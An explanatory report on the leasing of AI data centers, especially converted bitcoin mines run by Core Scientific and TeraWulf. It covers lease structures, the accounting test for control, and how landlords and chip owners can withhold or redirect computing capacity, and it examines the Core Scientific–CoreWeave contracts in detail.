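# Powered shells, colocation and converted crypto-mining sites: who controls the capacity of leased AI data centers

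## How AI data centers are leased, and why bitcoin mines became landlords

A data center is a building that houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling, network connections and physical security. Some AI companies own the data centers they use, but many rent, and renting tends to split a facility among several businesses. One company may own the land and hold the contract with the electric utility while another runs the cooling plant. The chips may belong to a cloud company that sells time on them to an AI developer with no stake in the building.

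Since 2024, bitcoin mining companies have become large landlords in this market. Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that compete to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the owner of a machine that finds an answer receives new bitcoin. Electricity is their largest running cost, so miners spent years finding sites with plentiful, cheap power and connecting them to the grid. They already had these connected sites when AI companies began to want more power than utilities could quickly connect.

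### From the grid to the chip

The industry measures data centers in megawatts (MW) because the electricity supply limits how many chips a building can run. Four or five companies may each own some of the property between the power line and the end user.

A data center's landlord does not always own the land under it. The bitcoin miner and developer TeraWulf, for example, rents about 183 acres at Lake Hawkeye in New York, according to its second-quarter results (TeraWulf, 2026). An AI company that leased space there would be leasing from a company that is itself a tenant.

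A utility then brings electricity to a substation, which lowers the voltage to a level the site can use. Core Scientific began as a bitcoin miner in 2017. According to its 2025 annual report, *Form 10-K*, the dedicated substations at its sites belong to the power supplier, the local utility or Core Scientific itself, depending on the site. Its ten sites drew on ten utilities at the end of 2025. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority supplied 150 MW in Kentucky, and the municipal utility of Denton, Texas, supplied the most, 394 MW. Core Scientific holds the supply agreements and provides the electricity to its tenants.

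Cooling and other overhead use part of a data center's power. The power left for the computers is called the critical IT load, and landlords usually quote that figure or something close to it when they announce a lease. Core Scientific had 1,426 MW of gross utility capacity at the end of 2025 and could lease about 920 MW of it to customers, or roughly 65%. TeraWulf expects to lease 401 MW of critical IT load from about 480 MW gross at its Justified campus in Kentucky, or 84%. The companies may count capacity differently, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that one design wastes more power. An announced figure in megawatts is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to gross capacity or critical IT load.

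Inside the building, switchgear and cables distribute the power, batteries and generators back it up, and a cooling plant removes the heat. The landlord may own this equipment, or the tenant may have installed it. The facility operator, which runs it from day to day, can be the landlord, the tenant or a contractor that neither owns.

The computers usually belong to yet another company. Many tenants are GPU clouds, companies that install AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs), often in rented buildings, and sell computing on them. Examples include CoreWeave, Core Scientific's largest tenant, and Fluidstack, which rents from TeraWulf. Their customers include the end users, the companies whose AI models run on the chips. An end user can also lease directly from the landlord, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did in its 20-year lease at Justified.

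### Shells, turnkey halls and cages

Leases differ first in how much of the building the landlord finishes. With a powered shell, the landlord provides the structure, utility power and fiber-optic connections, and the tenant installs the cooling, electrical distribution and computers. With a turnkey data center, the landlord also installs the cooling and electrical distribution, and the tenant brings in its computers.

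A shell costs the landlord less to build and gives the tenant more say over the design, but it also divides the construction work between them. *Data Center Tenancy Agreements* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP), recommends a clear contractual boundary between the developer's base building and the tenant's fit-out. The parties typically set this boundary in a technical guide that covers electrical and heat limits, cabling methods, and fire and security systems. If the tenant's cooling later proves inadequate, any dispute over responsibility will start with that guide.

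A tenant may choose a powered shell for security reasons. *Data Center Lease Considerations* (Bishop and Kuschel, 2026) explains that a tenant that manages its own construction may want the landlord to have little part in planning the improvements, while other tenants prefer that the landlord do most of the work. Bishop and Kuschel, partners at the law firm Morgan Lewis, describe what parties negotiate for, and a tenant with little bargaining power may get much less.

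Colocation refers to a continuing service in which a company supplies space, power, cooling and security for its customers' computers, so a turnkey hall can also be a colocation facility. The trade divides colocation into wholesale and retail. Quarles' *The Devil Is In The Data Center Occupancy Agreement*, an older guide from another law firm, put the line at roughly 300 kilowatts (kW), with wholesale above it. A wholesale customer takes its own separate space, normally under a lease, while a retail customer gets a caged area, a rack or part of a rack in a shared hall. The retail contract is usually a licence, which lets the customer use the space but gives it no interest in the property.

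That 300 kW threshold is small by AI standards. Core Scientific put traditional business and cloud racks, the cabinets that hold stacks of computers, at about 5 to 15 kW each. AI racks increasingly need 50 kW or more, and a growing number of deployments exceed 100 kW. So 300 kW would power 20 to 60 traditional racks, but only three to six AI racks at 50 to 100 kW each. Core Scientific's wholesale customers take whole suites, halls or buildings, often for initial terms of ten years or more, and a single customer can lease hundreds of megawatts.

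Companies use the terms "colocation", "lease" and "licence" loosely. Core Scientific calls its AI business colocation and its contracts leases, yet books much of the income as licence fees. BCLP describes the newer agreements as part property contract and part technology service contract. Large tenants increasingly sign one master agreement for many locations and add a separate order for each site. A tenant's rights depend on the contract's terms and on local property law, so the contract's name is a poor guide to them.

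### Rent, power bills and idle capacity

Wholesale leases commonly take one of two forms, which differ in who pays the operating expenses. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays rent plus nearly all the operating expenses of the space, including power, maintenance, taxes and insurance. Under a modified gross lease, the landlord pays some operating expenses and bills the tenant separately for power and sometimes for other variable costs.

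Some landlords use both types of lease. In July 2026, Core Scientific agreed to provide about 380 MW to the chipmaker AMD under a triple-net lease and about 150 MW to a GPU cloud business under a modified gross lease, according to StatementDog's earnings-call transcript, *Core Scientific Inc (CORZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

Core Scientific bills its colocation customers separately for power. Core Scientific (2026) reported that its colocation business earned $98.8 million in licence fees and $35.1 million in power fees in the second quarter of 2026. It recorded the same $35.1 million as a cost, so it passed the cost of electricity on to its customers without making a profit on it.

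Either form of lease often includes a take-or-pay commitment, under which the tenant pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses any. The landlord can borrow against this predictable income, and has less financial reason to care whether the chips are running. A tenant that keeps paying can leave a hall idle for months, perhaps while it waits for chips.

The landlord then worries mainly about whether the tenant can pay rent for ten or twenty years. GPU clouds are often young companies with large debts, so financially stronger companies sometimes guarantee their leases, as Google does for part of Fluidstack's lease obligations to TeraWulf.

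### Who holds the keys

A lease has to specify both who pays for maintenance and who does it. Whoever does the work can open the doors, reach the breakers and change the cooling settings. Bishop and Kuschel describe three ways to divide it.

In the landlord-run model, the landlord maintains everything except the tenant's own property, using its own staff or a service provider, so people working for the landlord control the power and cooling equipment. This can cost more, but it divides risk more clearly and suits a tenant with little experience of running a data center. Core Scientific's colocation service broadly fits this model, since it includes facility operations and security as well as space, power and cooling.

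A tenant in this position wants the right to replace the operator. Bishop and Kuschel say this right could be critical if maintenance problems keep recurring or a less experienced landlord takes over the lease. Landlords can be reluctant to grant it because the operating contract may be an extra source of income. A tenant that signs without it might have no remedy except a costly termination.

In the shared model, the landlord looks after the structure, the building systems and the common areas, and the tenant looks after its premises and equipment. The tenant can use its own staff or the operating company it uses elsewhere. Sometimes it instead hires an affiliate of the landlord to do its share of the work, which returns day-to-day control to the landlord's corporate group. Bishop and Kuschel warn that unless the lease and the operating contract are coordinated, the tenant could be liable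 to the landlord for failures by the landlord's own affiliate.

In the tenant-run model, the tenant handles nearly all maintenance and operation, and the landlord keeps only limited rights. This appeals to experienced tenants that want to keep the landlord out once the shell is complete. The tenant also takes on the liability that comes with control of the site. Depending on the length of the lease, the tenant's accountants may warn that the site might have to go on the tenant's balance sheet.

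Tenants negotiate over access even when they leave maintenance to others. According to Bishop and Kuschel, they may seek to restrict entry by the landlord and its agents, keep their own identity secret, and limit the landlord's freedom to sell the property to a competitor. Landlords contest this last restriction, which is uncommon in other kinds of lease. It matters under the landlord-run model because a competitor that bought the building could also acquire the staff who have access to it.

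### What a mine had, and what it lacked

A large bitcoin mine had a working grid connection, a substation and land to build on. By the mid-2020s the connection was the hardest of these to get. Core Scientific estimated that a conventional large data center takes 18 to 24 months or longer from site selection to switching on the power, not counting the time needed to connect to the grid. Utilities have also become wary of companies that reserve power they may never use, so they increasingly ask for large deposits at signing and minimum monthly payments. A mine that has drawn its full supply for years has already met most of these requirements.

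TeraWulf's two campuses in Kentucky suggest how much time an existing grid connection can save. The Justified campus already has a live substation and high-voltage transmission lines, and TeraWulf expects to deliver the first capacity to Anthropic in the second half of 2027. At the Muskie campus, which it bought in May 2026, TeraWulf has a utility contract for up to 1,000 MW. It expects the first electricity there in the fourth quarter of 2028, and the data halls will come in phases after that.

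The miners also had a strong financial reason to switch to leasing. In the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific's mining for its own account brought in $21.5 million and cost $33.7 million, including $17.9 million for power. Its colocation business earned a gross profit of $80.0 million on revenue of $136.7 million that quarter. A year earlier, mining had still earned a small gross profit and colocation had barely begun. New leases are also attractive to landlords, with Anthropic's contract at Justified averaging about $2.4 million a year per megawatt over its initial term.

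Bitcoin mines had little reason to pay for backup generators because mining tolerates interruptions. A machine that loses power for an hour loses an hour's chance of a reward and then carries on, since each guess is independent of the last. Miners could therefore accept interruptible electricity, which the supplier may cut off under agreed conditions in exchange for better terms. Core Scientific told investors that it tries to take advantage of such programs. An AI training run ties thousands of chips together, and an outage can stop all of them and destroy work done since the last saved copy. Users of public AI services also notice outages. Data center tenants therefore ask for compensation, the right to fix faults themselves, and the right to terminate the lease if interruptions continue.

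Cooling was another problem, because many mines were little more than sheds with large fans. Core Scientific acknowledged that designs optimized for air cooling are often insufficient for AI racks, and new developments increasingly use liquid cooling or both liquid and air. Liquid cooling needs pipes, pumps and heat exchangers that an ordinary mining shed does not have.

Mines often had limited fiber connections too, because mining machines exchange very little data with the outside world. Core Scientific said it was better prepared, and that it typically designed its powered shells to high-performance data center standards, with sufficient fiber. It also argued that mining had taught it to handle dense electrical loads and specialized cooling. The company does have experience with utilities and large electrical installations. But because it leases out space, it has an incentive to present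 its old buildings favorably, and its work at Pecos, in west Texas, suggests that less carried over from mining than it claimed.

Core Scientific began turning the Pecos bitcoin mine, which was using 300 MW of gross capacity, into an AI campus in early 2026. The company said that by April builders had set the interior footings of the first data hall and precast concrete walls were arriving. The campus uses the mine's land and power, but the hall that will hold the AI chips is new construction. Core Scientific hopes eventually to expand the campus to about 1,500 MW gross, five times what the mine used.

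Operators convert mines in stages and can keep mining during the work. TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in New York had 245 MW of mining capacity and only 22.5 MW of AI capacity in late 2025, according to Blockspace's *TeraWulf Q3 earnings*. By July 2026, TeraWulf was earning rent on 102 MW of critical IT load there, had another 336 MW under construction, and was repurposing parts of the mine for the expansion. Core Scientific planned, according to its annual report, to keep mining during conversion only to use power it had already committed to take and to honor a few hosting contracts.

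Even with an existing grid connection, the building is expensive and slow to equip. High-voltage transformers, switchgear, generators and advanced cooling systems can take 12 to 18 months or longer to arrive, and Core Scientific expects such delays and shortages of skilled labor to matter increasingly. The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining* reported that estimated costs at Lake Mariner have risen from roughly $8.6 million to about $9.1 million per megawatt. At the higher rate, the 336 MW under construction in July would cost about $3.1 billion. If Justified costs the same per megawatt, Anthropic's rent would cover its construction in a little under four years, before interest and operating expenses.

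### The scale of conversion in late 2026

Core Scientific counts Applied Digital, Cipher, Galaxy Digital, Hut 8, IREN and TeraWulf among the mining companies that compete with it for AI tenants. The table shows where three of these landlords stood, based on their results of July and August 2026. Hut 8's figure comes from Hut 8 (2026). TeraWulf's total combines Lake Mariner and Justified but excludes a joint venture at Abernathy, because TeraWulf has agreed to sell its share.

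| Landlord | Capacity leased (MW) | Tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | about 1,100 | CoreWeave; AMD; GPU clouds |
| Hut 8 | 949 | Fluidstack at River Bend; further leases at Beacon Point |
| TeraWulf | about 839 | Fluidstack and Core42 at Lake Mariner; Anthropic at Justified |

These leases total almost 2,900 MW, although the companies measure capacity slightly differently. Some of the capacity is on land that never held a mine, because the former miners now also develop new sites. Fluidstack rents from two of the three landlords.

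Much of the leased capacity has not been built yet. TeraWulf was collecting rent on 102 of its 839 MW in July. According to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026), Core Scientific was billing for 485 MW by the time of its third-quarter results. That is less than half of what it had leased. Until a hall is ready, the tenant has only a contract with the landlord, who controls the site, the power and the construction schedule.

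Other miners are only now starting to earn rent. Cipher recorded its first revenue from an AI lease in the third quarter of 2026 and extended the lease at its Barber Lake site to 20 years, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Core Scientific is further along. Colocation already makes up 92% of its revenue, and it expects to stop mining bitcoin before the end of the year, according to Chowdhary's *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026* (2026).

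## What it means to control computing capacity

Splitting control of computing capacity into two powers, withholding and redirecting, makes it easier to compare the companies that share it. A landlord that can switch off a data hall can withhold capacity, but may not know what the tenant's chips are running. The GPU cloud that owns those chips can redirect them to a new customer within minutes, though it may have no say over the electricity.

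### Stopping one user and serving another

Withholding capacity means stopping its current user from using it, while redirecting capacity means making it available to a different user.

A landlord whose staff run the electrical plant can withhold capacity by opening a breaker and keeping the backup generators off. This stops the chips, but the landlord can't compute anything with them. The tenant owns the chips and holds the passwords and encryption keys, so turning the power back on would only let the tenant use them again.

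The landlord might eventually redirect the hall's space, power and cooling to a new tenant, but the old tenant's racks have to be removed and the new tenant's installed first. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), a newsletter's guide to hardware prices, describes a liquid-cooled Nvidia rack that holds 72 AI chips, draws 132 to 140 kW and weighs nearly 4,000 pounds in its crate. A 100 MW hall could power more than 700 of them. So redirecting the hall's power to another tenant may take months, even though chips that stay in place can change users in minutes.

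A company can also have the power to redirect capacity without the power to withhold it. For example, a guarantor with the right to take over a lease if the tenant defaults could then choose the next occupant, but it can't remove a tenant that keeps paying. Similarly, a colocation company with the right to move a customer to an equivalent cage can give the first cage to someone else while the customer continues computing in the second.

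### Lawful, possible and profitable

Whether a company has either power depends on whether the law and its contracts allow the act, whether the act is physically possible, and whether it would be profitable. Often an act meets some of these conditions but not others.

A landlord's technician may be physically able to cut off a tenant that has paid its rent, even though the lease forbids it. A lease may also give the landlord the right to suspend service, but if the tenant runs the whole site, having installed its own generators and hired the guards, the landlord may have to go to court to use that right. A landlord with both the right and the means to remove a tenant may still lose money by doing so if nobody else wants the hall.

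The questions of what is lawful, what is possible and what is profitable each need different evidence. Contracts and statutes show what is lawful, although a court may read them differently from either party. To find out what is possible, an investigator would need the electrical drawings, the staff rota and the list of people with access to the control systems. Profitability depends on the current market rent, the landlord's debts and the damages the landlord might owe.

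The answers also change over time. A tenant's default can make an eviction lawful that would have been a breach a week earlier, and a rise in rents can make a vacancy profitable for the landlord. A landlord can also cut power much faster than a court can respond. A tenant that wins damages two years after an illegal shutdown has still lost the computing, so the landlord's ability to shut it down can matter in a negotiation, even if doing so would be illegal, as long as the landlord seems willing to do it.

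### The accounting definition of control

ASC 842, the standard that US companies use to decide which contracts to report as leases, gives a precise definition of control over a rented asset. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the standard, and the accounting firm Deloitte publishes a guide that reproduces its text.

According to Deloitte's *3.2 Definition of a Lease*, a contract is or contains a lease, whatever its title, if it gives the customer control over how an identified asset is used for some period, in return for money or something else of value. The customer has that control if, throughout the period, it has the right to obtain substantially all of the economic benefits from using the asset and the right to direct its use.

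The customer must have a right to an identified asset. Deloitte's *3.3 Identified Asset* explains that a contract can specify the asset explicitly, for instance by serial number, or implicitly, if the supplier has only one asset that would do. Part of a larger asset counts if it is physically distinct, like one floor of a building. A share of capacity that is not physically distinct counts only if it makes up substantially all of the asset's capacity, which Deloitte takes to mean 90% or more. In one of its examples, a customer has no identified asset when it stores 1,000 pallets in a warehouse with room for 10,000 and the operator can move them at will. The customer would have one if the warehouse had room for only 1,100 pallets and the operator had nowhere else to put them. By the same reasoning, a tenant with its own data hall has an identified asset, while a customer entitled to 10 MW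 somewhere on a 100 MW campus probably does not.

Even a named asset fails the test if the supplier has a substantive right to swap it for another. The right is substantive only if the supplier has the practical ability to make the swap throughout the period of use and expects the benefits to exceed the costs. A storage company that can cheaply move a customer's boxes to another locker to make room for new customers meets both conditions. A data center landlord would need an equivalent hall ready, and would have to count the cost of moving and testing the equipment and the tenant's losses during the downtime. These costs could be modest for a single cage but would be enormous for a 100 MW hall. A customer that can't readily tell whether the right is substantive must presume that it isn't.

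Deloitte's *3.4 Right to Control the Use of the Identified Asset* explains that a customer can obtain an asset's economic benefits by using it, subletting it or holding it so that nobody else can use it. A tenant that leaves its hall idle under a take-or-pay lease can therefore still satisfy the economic-benefits part of the test.

To have the right to direct an asset's use, the customer must be able to change how and for what purpose it is used, including what it produces, when, where and whether it runs at all. The right to operate or maintain the asset is generally not enough. Deloitte gives the example of a refrigerated storage unit that only the supplier's employees may enter. They move the goods, but the customer directs the use because it decides what to store and when. A tenant in a landlord-run data hall is in much the same position, because it decides what the computers do even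 though the landlord's staff control the doors and the cooling.

The test can produce a different result for the chips than for the hall that houses them. Deloitte discusses a telecommunications company that dedicates many servers to one customer but chooses which server handles each task. The customer has no lease, even though some of the servers are on its own premises. In a companion case, the customer has a single server and decides what data it stores and carries, and the contract contains a lease. An end user that buys computing from a GPU cloud's shared pool resembles the first customer. One that rents a specified cluster and decides what runs on every machine is closer to the second, so the hall and the chips in a single building may be leased separately.

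### What the accounting test misses

Companies assess a substitution right when they sign the contract, and they must ignore later events that seem unlikely at that point. Deloitte's examples of such events include a future customer offering an above-market price and a large change in the market price. Prices do change in this industry. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in May 2026 that rents for its H100 chips had risen about 20% since January, according to Invezz's *IREN jumps 13% as Dell Blackwell deal supercharges AI push* (2026). A supplier that had no reason to move a customer when it signed the contract might have one a few years later.

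The test also largely excludes rights that a supplier can use only in a default or emergency. If a supplier can substitute the asset only after a specified event, it lacks the practical ability to do so throughout the period of use, so its substitution right does not count. Under the standard, terms that protect the supplier's property, staff or legal compliance limit what the customer has rented but don't by themselves defeat the customer's control. A landlord could hold broad powers to disconnect equipment in a fire or retake the hall after a default, and the tenant would still control the hall for accounting purposes.

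Another gap is that the standard ranks operating rights low. Deloitte quotes the FASB's reasoning that a supplier's operational decisions have no effect on the economic benefits if the customer decides not to use the asset. That is true, but a customer that does want to use the asset depends completely on those decisions. If the operator cuts the power on Sunday, a training run that the tenant scheduled for Monday will fail. The test is therefore a better guide to who can redirect capacity from day to day than to who can withhold it. It also leaves out the electric utility, because it compares only the customer with the supplier.

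### The case for the landlord

People in the industry disagree about whether the landlord or the chip owner has the stronger position. The argument for the landlord rests on three premises:

1. Connected grid power is scarcer than chips.
2. A tenant cannot quickly move to another site.
3. The landlord can take advantage of the tenant's dependence.

There is good evidence that power is scarce. The bank MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (May 2026) said that energy had replaced silicon as the tighter constraint on AI's expansion. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, reported that the large sites it tracks through satellite images and permits took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1,000 MW. Chips can arrive sooner if a hall is ready for them. In May 2026 the bitcoin miner IREN agreed to buy about $1.6 billion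 of Nvidia systems from Dell for existing data centers in Childress, Texas, and expected them to be ready by early 2027, according to Reuters' *IREN to buy Blackwell systems from Dell for about $1.6 billion* (2026).

But chips are scarce too. The H100 is an older model, and rents usually fall as newer chips appear, so a 20% rise suggests a shortage. The rise doesn't show whether chips, power or space are short, because the rent covers all three. IREN's co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, said that the bottleneck was "delivered data center and GPU capacity", according to The Energy Mag's *IREN Reports Q3 FY26 Results and $3.4 Billion NVIDIA AI Cloud Contract*. Roberts sells both, so he is hardly neutral. Inventories would be better evidence, because chips stored for lack of halls would show that power is the tighter limit, and finished halls left empty for lack of chips would show that chips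 are.

Whether a tenant can move depends on whether it has to take its hardware along. Moving 700 liquid-cooled racks requires another hall with enough power and the right cooling, and few of those are likely to be free at short notice. But a tenant with spare chips in another landlord's building could copy its models and data there and resume work without moving the racks. One could test this by checking how much spare capacity the tenant has elsewhere and how long earlier moves took.

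The last premise looks weakest while a lease is running. Scarce power helps a landlord when it negotiates a new lease, a renewal or an expansion. But a tenant partway through a 12-year term has already fixed its rent and its right to stay, so the landlord would have to find that the tenant had breached the lease or risk breaching it itself. The termination and suspension clauses would show what the landlord may do, and past disputes would show whether landlords use those rights.

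### The case for the chip owner

The rival argument also has three premises:

1. A building without chips computes nothing.
2. The chips are worth more than the building.
3. Only the chip owner can decide whose work runs on them.

The first is true but settles little, since chips without electricity compute nothing either. Computing requires both, and each owner could stop it.

The cost figures support the second premise. Epoch AI estimated a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computer hardware and $14 billion for everything else. It is less clear that the bigger investment brings more control. A company with $3 billion of chips in someone else's building has a lot to lose from an outage, which could make it more willing to accept the landlord's terms. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party's investment would be worth much less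 outside the relationship, so the other party can demand a better deal. The landlord faces the same problem because it can't move the building. The resale price of used chips and the rent on a vacated hall would show which of them is more exposed.

The third premise is the strongest. Core Scientific says colocation customers deploy and manage their own hardware and keep control of it, as well as their software and data. A landlord with no access to the machines can't assign them to another user. The chip owner normally can, although its contract with an end user may forbid it. The relevant evidence is who holds the administrator credentials and whether the contract reserves particular machines for one customer.

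The two arguments are mostly about different kinds of control. Scarce electricity and immobile racks help a landlord withhold capacity and let it choose the next tenant when a lease ends. Owning the chips lets a company redirect them during the lease. One company can hold both positions. IREN is buying the Dell systems for its own campus to serve a five-year, $3.4 billion cloud contract, according to Converge Digest's *IREN Orders $1.6B of Dell Blackwell Systems* (2026). It will be able to cut the power and reassign the chips, subject to its commitments to the customer.

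Researchers in compute governance, who study how governments might regulate AI through the hardware it needs, have not settled which owner matters more. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that about 40% of data centers were colocation facilities. It found that a lack of spare grid capacity already limited growth in several regions, which supports the view that the landlord matters more. It also suggested that data centers could be a useful place to monitor and regulate AI, but it defined a data center as both the infrastructure and the computers, so the suggestion doesn't favor either owner.

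*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries in the global south could gain influence over AI if developers depend on data centers there. Like the landlord's argument, this ties influence to the building's location. But a government's influence comes from its power to make law, and a private landlord has no equivalent power.

### A month's shutdown at a 100 MW hall

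If a landlord shut a hall with 100 MW of critical IT load that it leased to a GPU cloud, and collected no rent for a month, it would forgo roughly $12 million. This estimate uses the rent implied by Core Scientific's contracts with CoreWeave, which are worth $10.2 billion over 12 years for about 590 MW. That works out to about $1.44 million per megawatt a year, or $144 million a year for the hall.

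At 140 kW each, the hall could run about 714 of the 72-chip Nvidia racks. Purchase orders reviewed by Data Gravity in August 2026 showed a price of just under $5 million per rack, or about $5.7 million including installation. The shutdown would idle hardware that cost about $3.6 billion, or $4.1 billion including installation. These prices come from small orders, and large buyers pay less. Network and storage equipment would also use some of the power, so the hall could run fewer racks.

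Other estimates are slightly lower. Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt implies $3 billion of hardware for 100 MW. Young Liu, chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, estimates that a gigawatt site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That is about $3.2 billion per 100 MW.

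A month's outage does not damage the chips, so the tenant loses only the computing it could have sold. Data Gravity calculates that an owner selling 80% of its chip-hours needs about $2.88 per chip-hour to cover the hardware and colocation fees. The tenant would normally sell about 30 million chip-hours a month from the hall, for roughly $86 million at that price. Epoch AI's cost model gives a similar range. It estimates that owning and running a large AI data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $71 million a month for 100 MW. That would rise to about $108 million if the hardware lasted only three years.

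So the tenant would lose about $74 million even after saving a month's rent, roughly six times what the landlord would give up. A shutdown is therefore a serious threat, but the landlord also risks having to pay damages and, if the outage allows the tenant to terminate, losing the remaining rent on a lease worth $1.7 billion over its full 12-year term.

The landlord could be more tempted to replace the tenant. Anthropic's lease at TeraWulf's Justified campus averages about $2.4 million per megawatt a year, and at that rate the landlord would earn $96 million a year more from the hall. If the hall stood empty for a year between tenants, the landlord would forgo $144 million and make it back from the extra rent in 18 months. This calculation leaves out the cost of refitting the hall and any damages owed to the old tenant, and the two contracts may divide construction costs differently. A landlord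 that lawfully took back the hall after a default would probably owe no damages, so changing tenants would pay off sooner.

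## Core Scientific and CoreWeave: one arrangement in full

CoreWeave was Core Scientific's only AI tenant in 2024 and 2025, so the AI leasing figures in Core Scientific's accounts for those years all relate to CoreWeave. The accounts show who paid for the buildings and how much each company had at stake, but much of the contract remains private.

### From 16 MW to 590 MW

Core Scientific came out of bankruptcy in January 2024. The next month it signed a long-term contract to provide CoreWeave with 16 MW in Austin, Texas. In June it announced agreements for about 200 MW more, which it expected to bring in over $3.5 billion during their initial 12-year terms.

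CoreWeave then took more space through a series of options. An option lets its holder claim capacity on agreed terms, usually within a set period, and the landlord normally has to keep that capacity free in the meantime. CoreWeave could therefore keep other tenants out of a site before leasing it.

In early 2025 a further agreement added $1.2 billion of business at Denton, Texas, and brought the total to about 590 MW at six sites, according to Core Scientific. The price hardly changed, working out to about $1.46 million per megawatt a year for the June 2024 agreements and about $1.44 million for the full 590 MW.

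The companies signed these deals within about a year, but the halls have taken much longer to build. At the end of 2025, Core Scientific was billing CoreWeave for 120 MW. By its third-quarter 2026 results, it was billing for 485 MW, and its colocation revenue had risen nearly 60% in three months to $215.4 million, NewsBTC reported.

CoreWeave is no longer Core Scientific's only tenant. In July 2026 Core Scientific signed agreements with AMD and a GPU cloud business for about 530 MW, leaving CoreWeave with a little over half of the leased capacity. The new tenants' halls are unlikely to have opened within a few months of signing, so CoreWeave probably still pays for nearly all of the 485 MW.

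### What the monthly fee covers

CoreWeave orders space from Core Scientific under licensing agreements. Core Scientific reports these agreements as leases because the right to use the space outweighs the services that come with it.

As in other take-or-pay leases, CoreWeave pays a fixed monthly fee for each megawatt that Core Scientific has made ready, plus variable charges. At the end of 2025, Core Scientific expected $1.77 billion in payments from halls already in service. It expected another $8.17 billion, which it described as noncancellable, from leases that had not yet begun.

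Each 12-year term that had not begun by then runs from when its lease starts, not when it was signed. A hall that opened in early 2026 would come up for renewal in 2038, and one that opens in 2027 would come up in 2039. CoreWeave will therefore negotiate its renewals at different times, and Core Scientific may have to wait years after the first expiry before it can offer a whole campus to another tenant.

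Some of the agreements also include options to extend the term. Core Scientific leaves these out of its forecasts because it does not consider their use reasonably certain. If CoreWeave holds the options, as tenants usually do, Core Scientific can't promise a hall to another tenant until CoreWeave has declined to extend.

The fixed fee includes physical security and routine maintenance. Core Scientific must also stand ready to deliver power throughout the term. It negotiates with the utilities but passes the cost of electricity on to CoreWeave, which therefore bears the risk of a price rise.

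CoreWeave can also ask Core Scientific to maintain CoreWeave's equipment for an extra charge, so the landlord's staff may sometimes handle the tenant's machines, with the tenant's permission. Maintenance and other small items brought in only $1.6 million in 2025, about 3% of colocation revenue.

### Who pays for construction

CoreWeave has paid for most of the conversion of Core Scientific's crypto mines into AI data centers. Core Scientific told investors that CoreWeave funds the projects almost entirely and that its own contribution is capped at a fixed dollar amount. If transformers become more expensive or a tariff raises the price of steel, CoreWeave pays most of the difference.

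Some of the money from CoreWeave pays for work that Core Scientific orders on CoreWeave's behalf. Core Scientific collects this money before it pays the contractors, so it does not have to finance the work itself. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave owed it $337 million for such work.

The rest is an advance on the monthly fees. CoreWeave pays for part of Core Scientific's own site development, and Core Scientific later credits the money against CoreWeave's fees, generally within 30 months of the start of the order. The advance is much like a loan from tenant to landlord. CoreWeave provided about $555 million of this funding in 2025, and at the end of the year Core Scientific still had $554 million to earn by providing space.

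The payment schedule shows how the credit affects CoreWeave's bills. For the 120 MW in service at the end of 2025, Core Scientific expected to receive the following fixed payments:

| Year | Expected payments | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $86.5 million | $0.72 million |
| 2027 | $89.4 million | $0.75 million |
| 2028 | $136.2 million | $1.14 million |
| 2029 | $164.8 million | $1.37 million |
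| 2030 | $170.5 million | $1.42 million |

The 2030 figure is close to the average rate for the whole 590 MW. CoreWeave pays about half as much in 2026 and 2027, and the jump in 2028 is consistent with a credit that runs out after about 30 months. Over the first four years, CoreWeave pays about $205 million less in total than it would at the 2030 rate. Annual rent increases may explain some of that difference, but the advance probably explains most of it.

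Core Scientific had just left bankruptcy when its relationship with CoreWeave began, which may be why CoreWeave, the tenant, financed its landlord. The money reduced the amount Core Scientific had to borrow, but CoreWeave risked losing it if a hall was never finished.

CoreWeave pays Core Scientific a lower rent than Anthropic pays TeraWulf because CoreWeave's fee covers much less of the building. At the end of 2025, the property that Core Scientific was leasing to CoreWeave had cost it $171 million, or roughly $1.4 million per megawatt in service, compared with about $9.1 million per megawatt at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner. Part of the difference arises because Core Scientific itself rents a building that holds some of the space, but most of it must come from equipment that CoreWeave paid for.

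This weakens Core Scientific's incentive to replace CoreWeave with a tenant that pays more. If CoreWeave owns the switchgear and cooling plant it paid for, it could presumably take them when it left. Core Scientific might then have to spend another $7.7 million per megawatt on a finished hall, which would take eight years to recover from about $1 million a year in extra rent. If the equipment stays with the building, the extra rent would be nearly all profit.

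### The terms that stay private

The contract would settle that question, but Core Scientific did not attach any CoreWeave agreement to its 2025 annual report, even in redacted form. It did list several electricity contracts among the exhibits, including partly redacted ones with Duke Energy and the city of Dalton, Georgia, and one with the Tennessee Valley Authority, for power in Kentucky, that is not marked as redacted. Investors can therefore learn more about how Core Scientific buys power in Kentucky than about how CoreWeave, its largest tenant, could leave.

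Core Scientific warned in its annual report that failures of its critical systems could lead to financial penalties, and said that its customer contracts typically limit its liability. It didn't disclose the uptime it has promised or the size of any penalty. If a tenant's compensation were capped at a few months' fees, the tenant would bear most of the cost of a long outage.

The guarantees do not apply in grid emergencies. If a grid operator orders a site to cut its power use, as Texas law now allows, the order counts as force majeure under the contracts, an event outside the parties' control that excuses a failure to perform. Core Scientific has backup generators for such cases, but it warned that they may not be enough for a large or long interruption. CoreWeave could then lose computing capacity and have no claim against Core Scientific.

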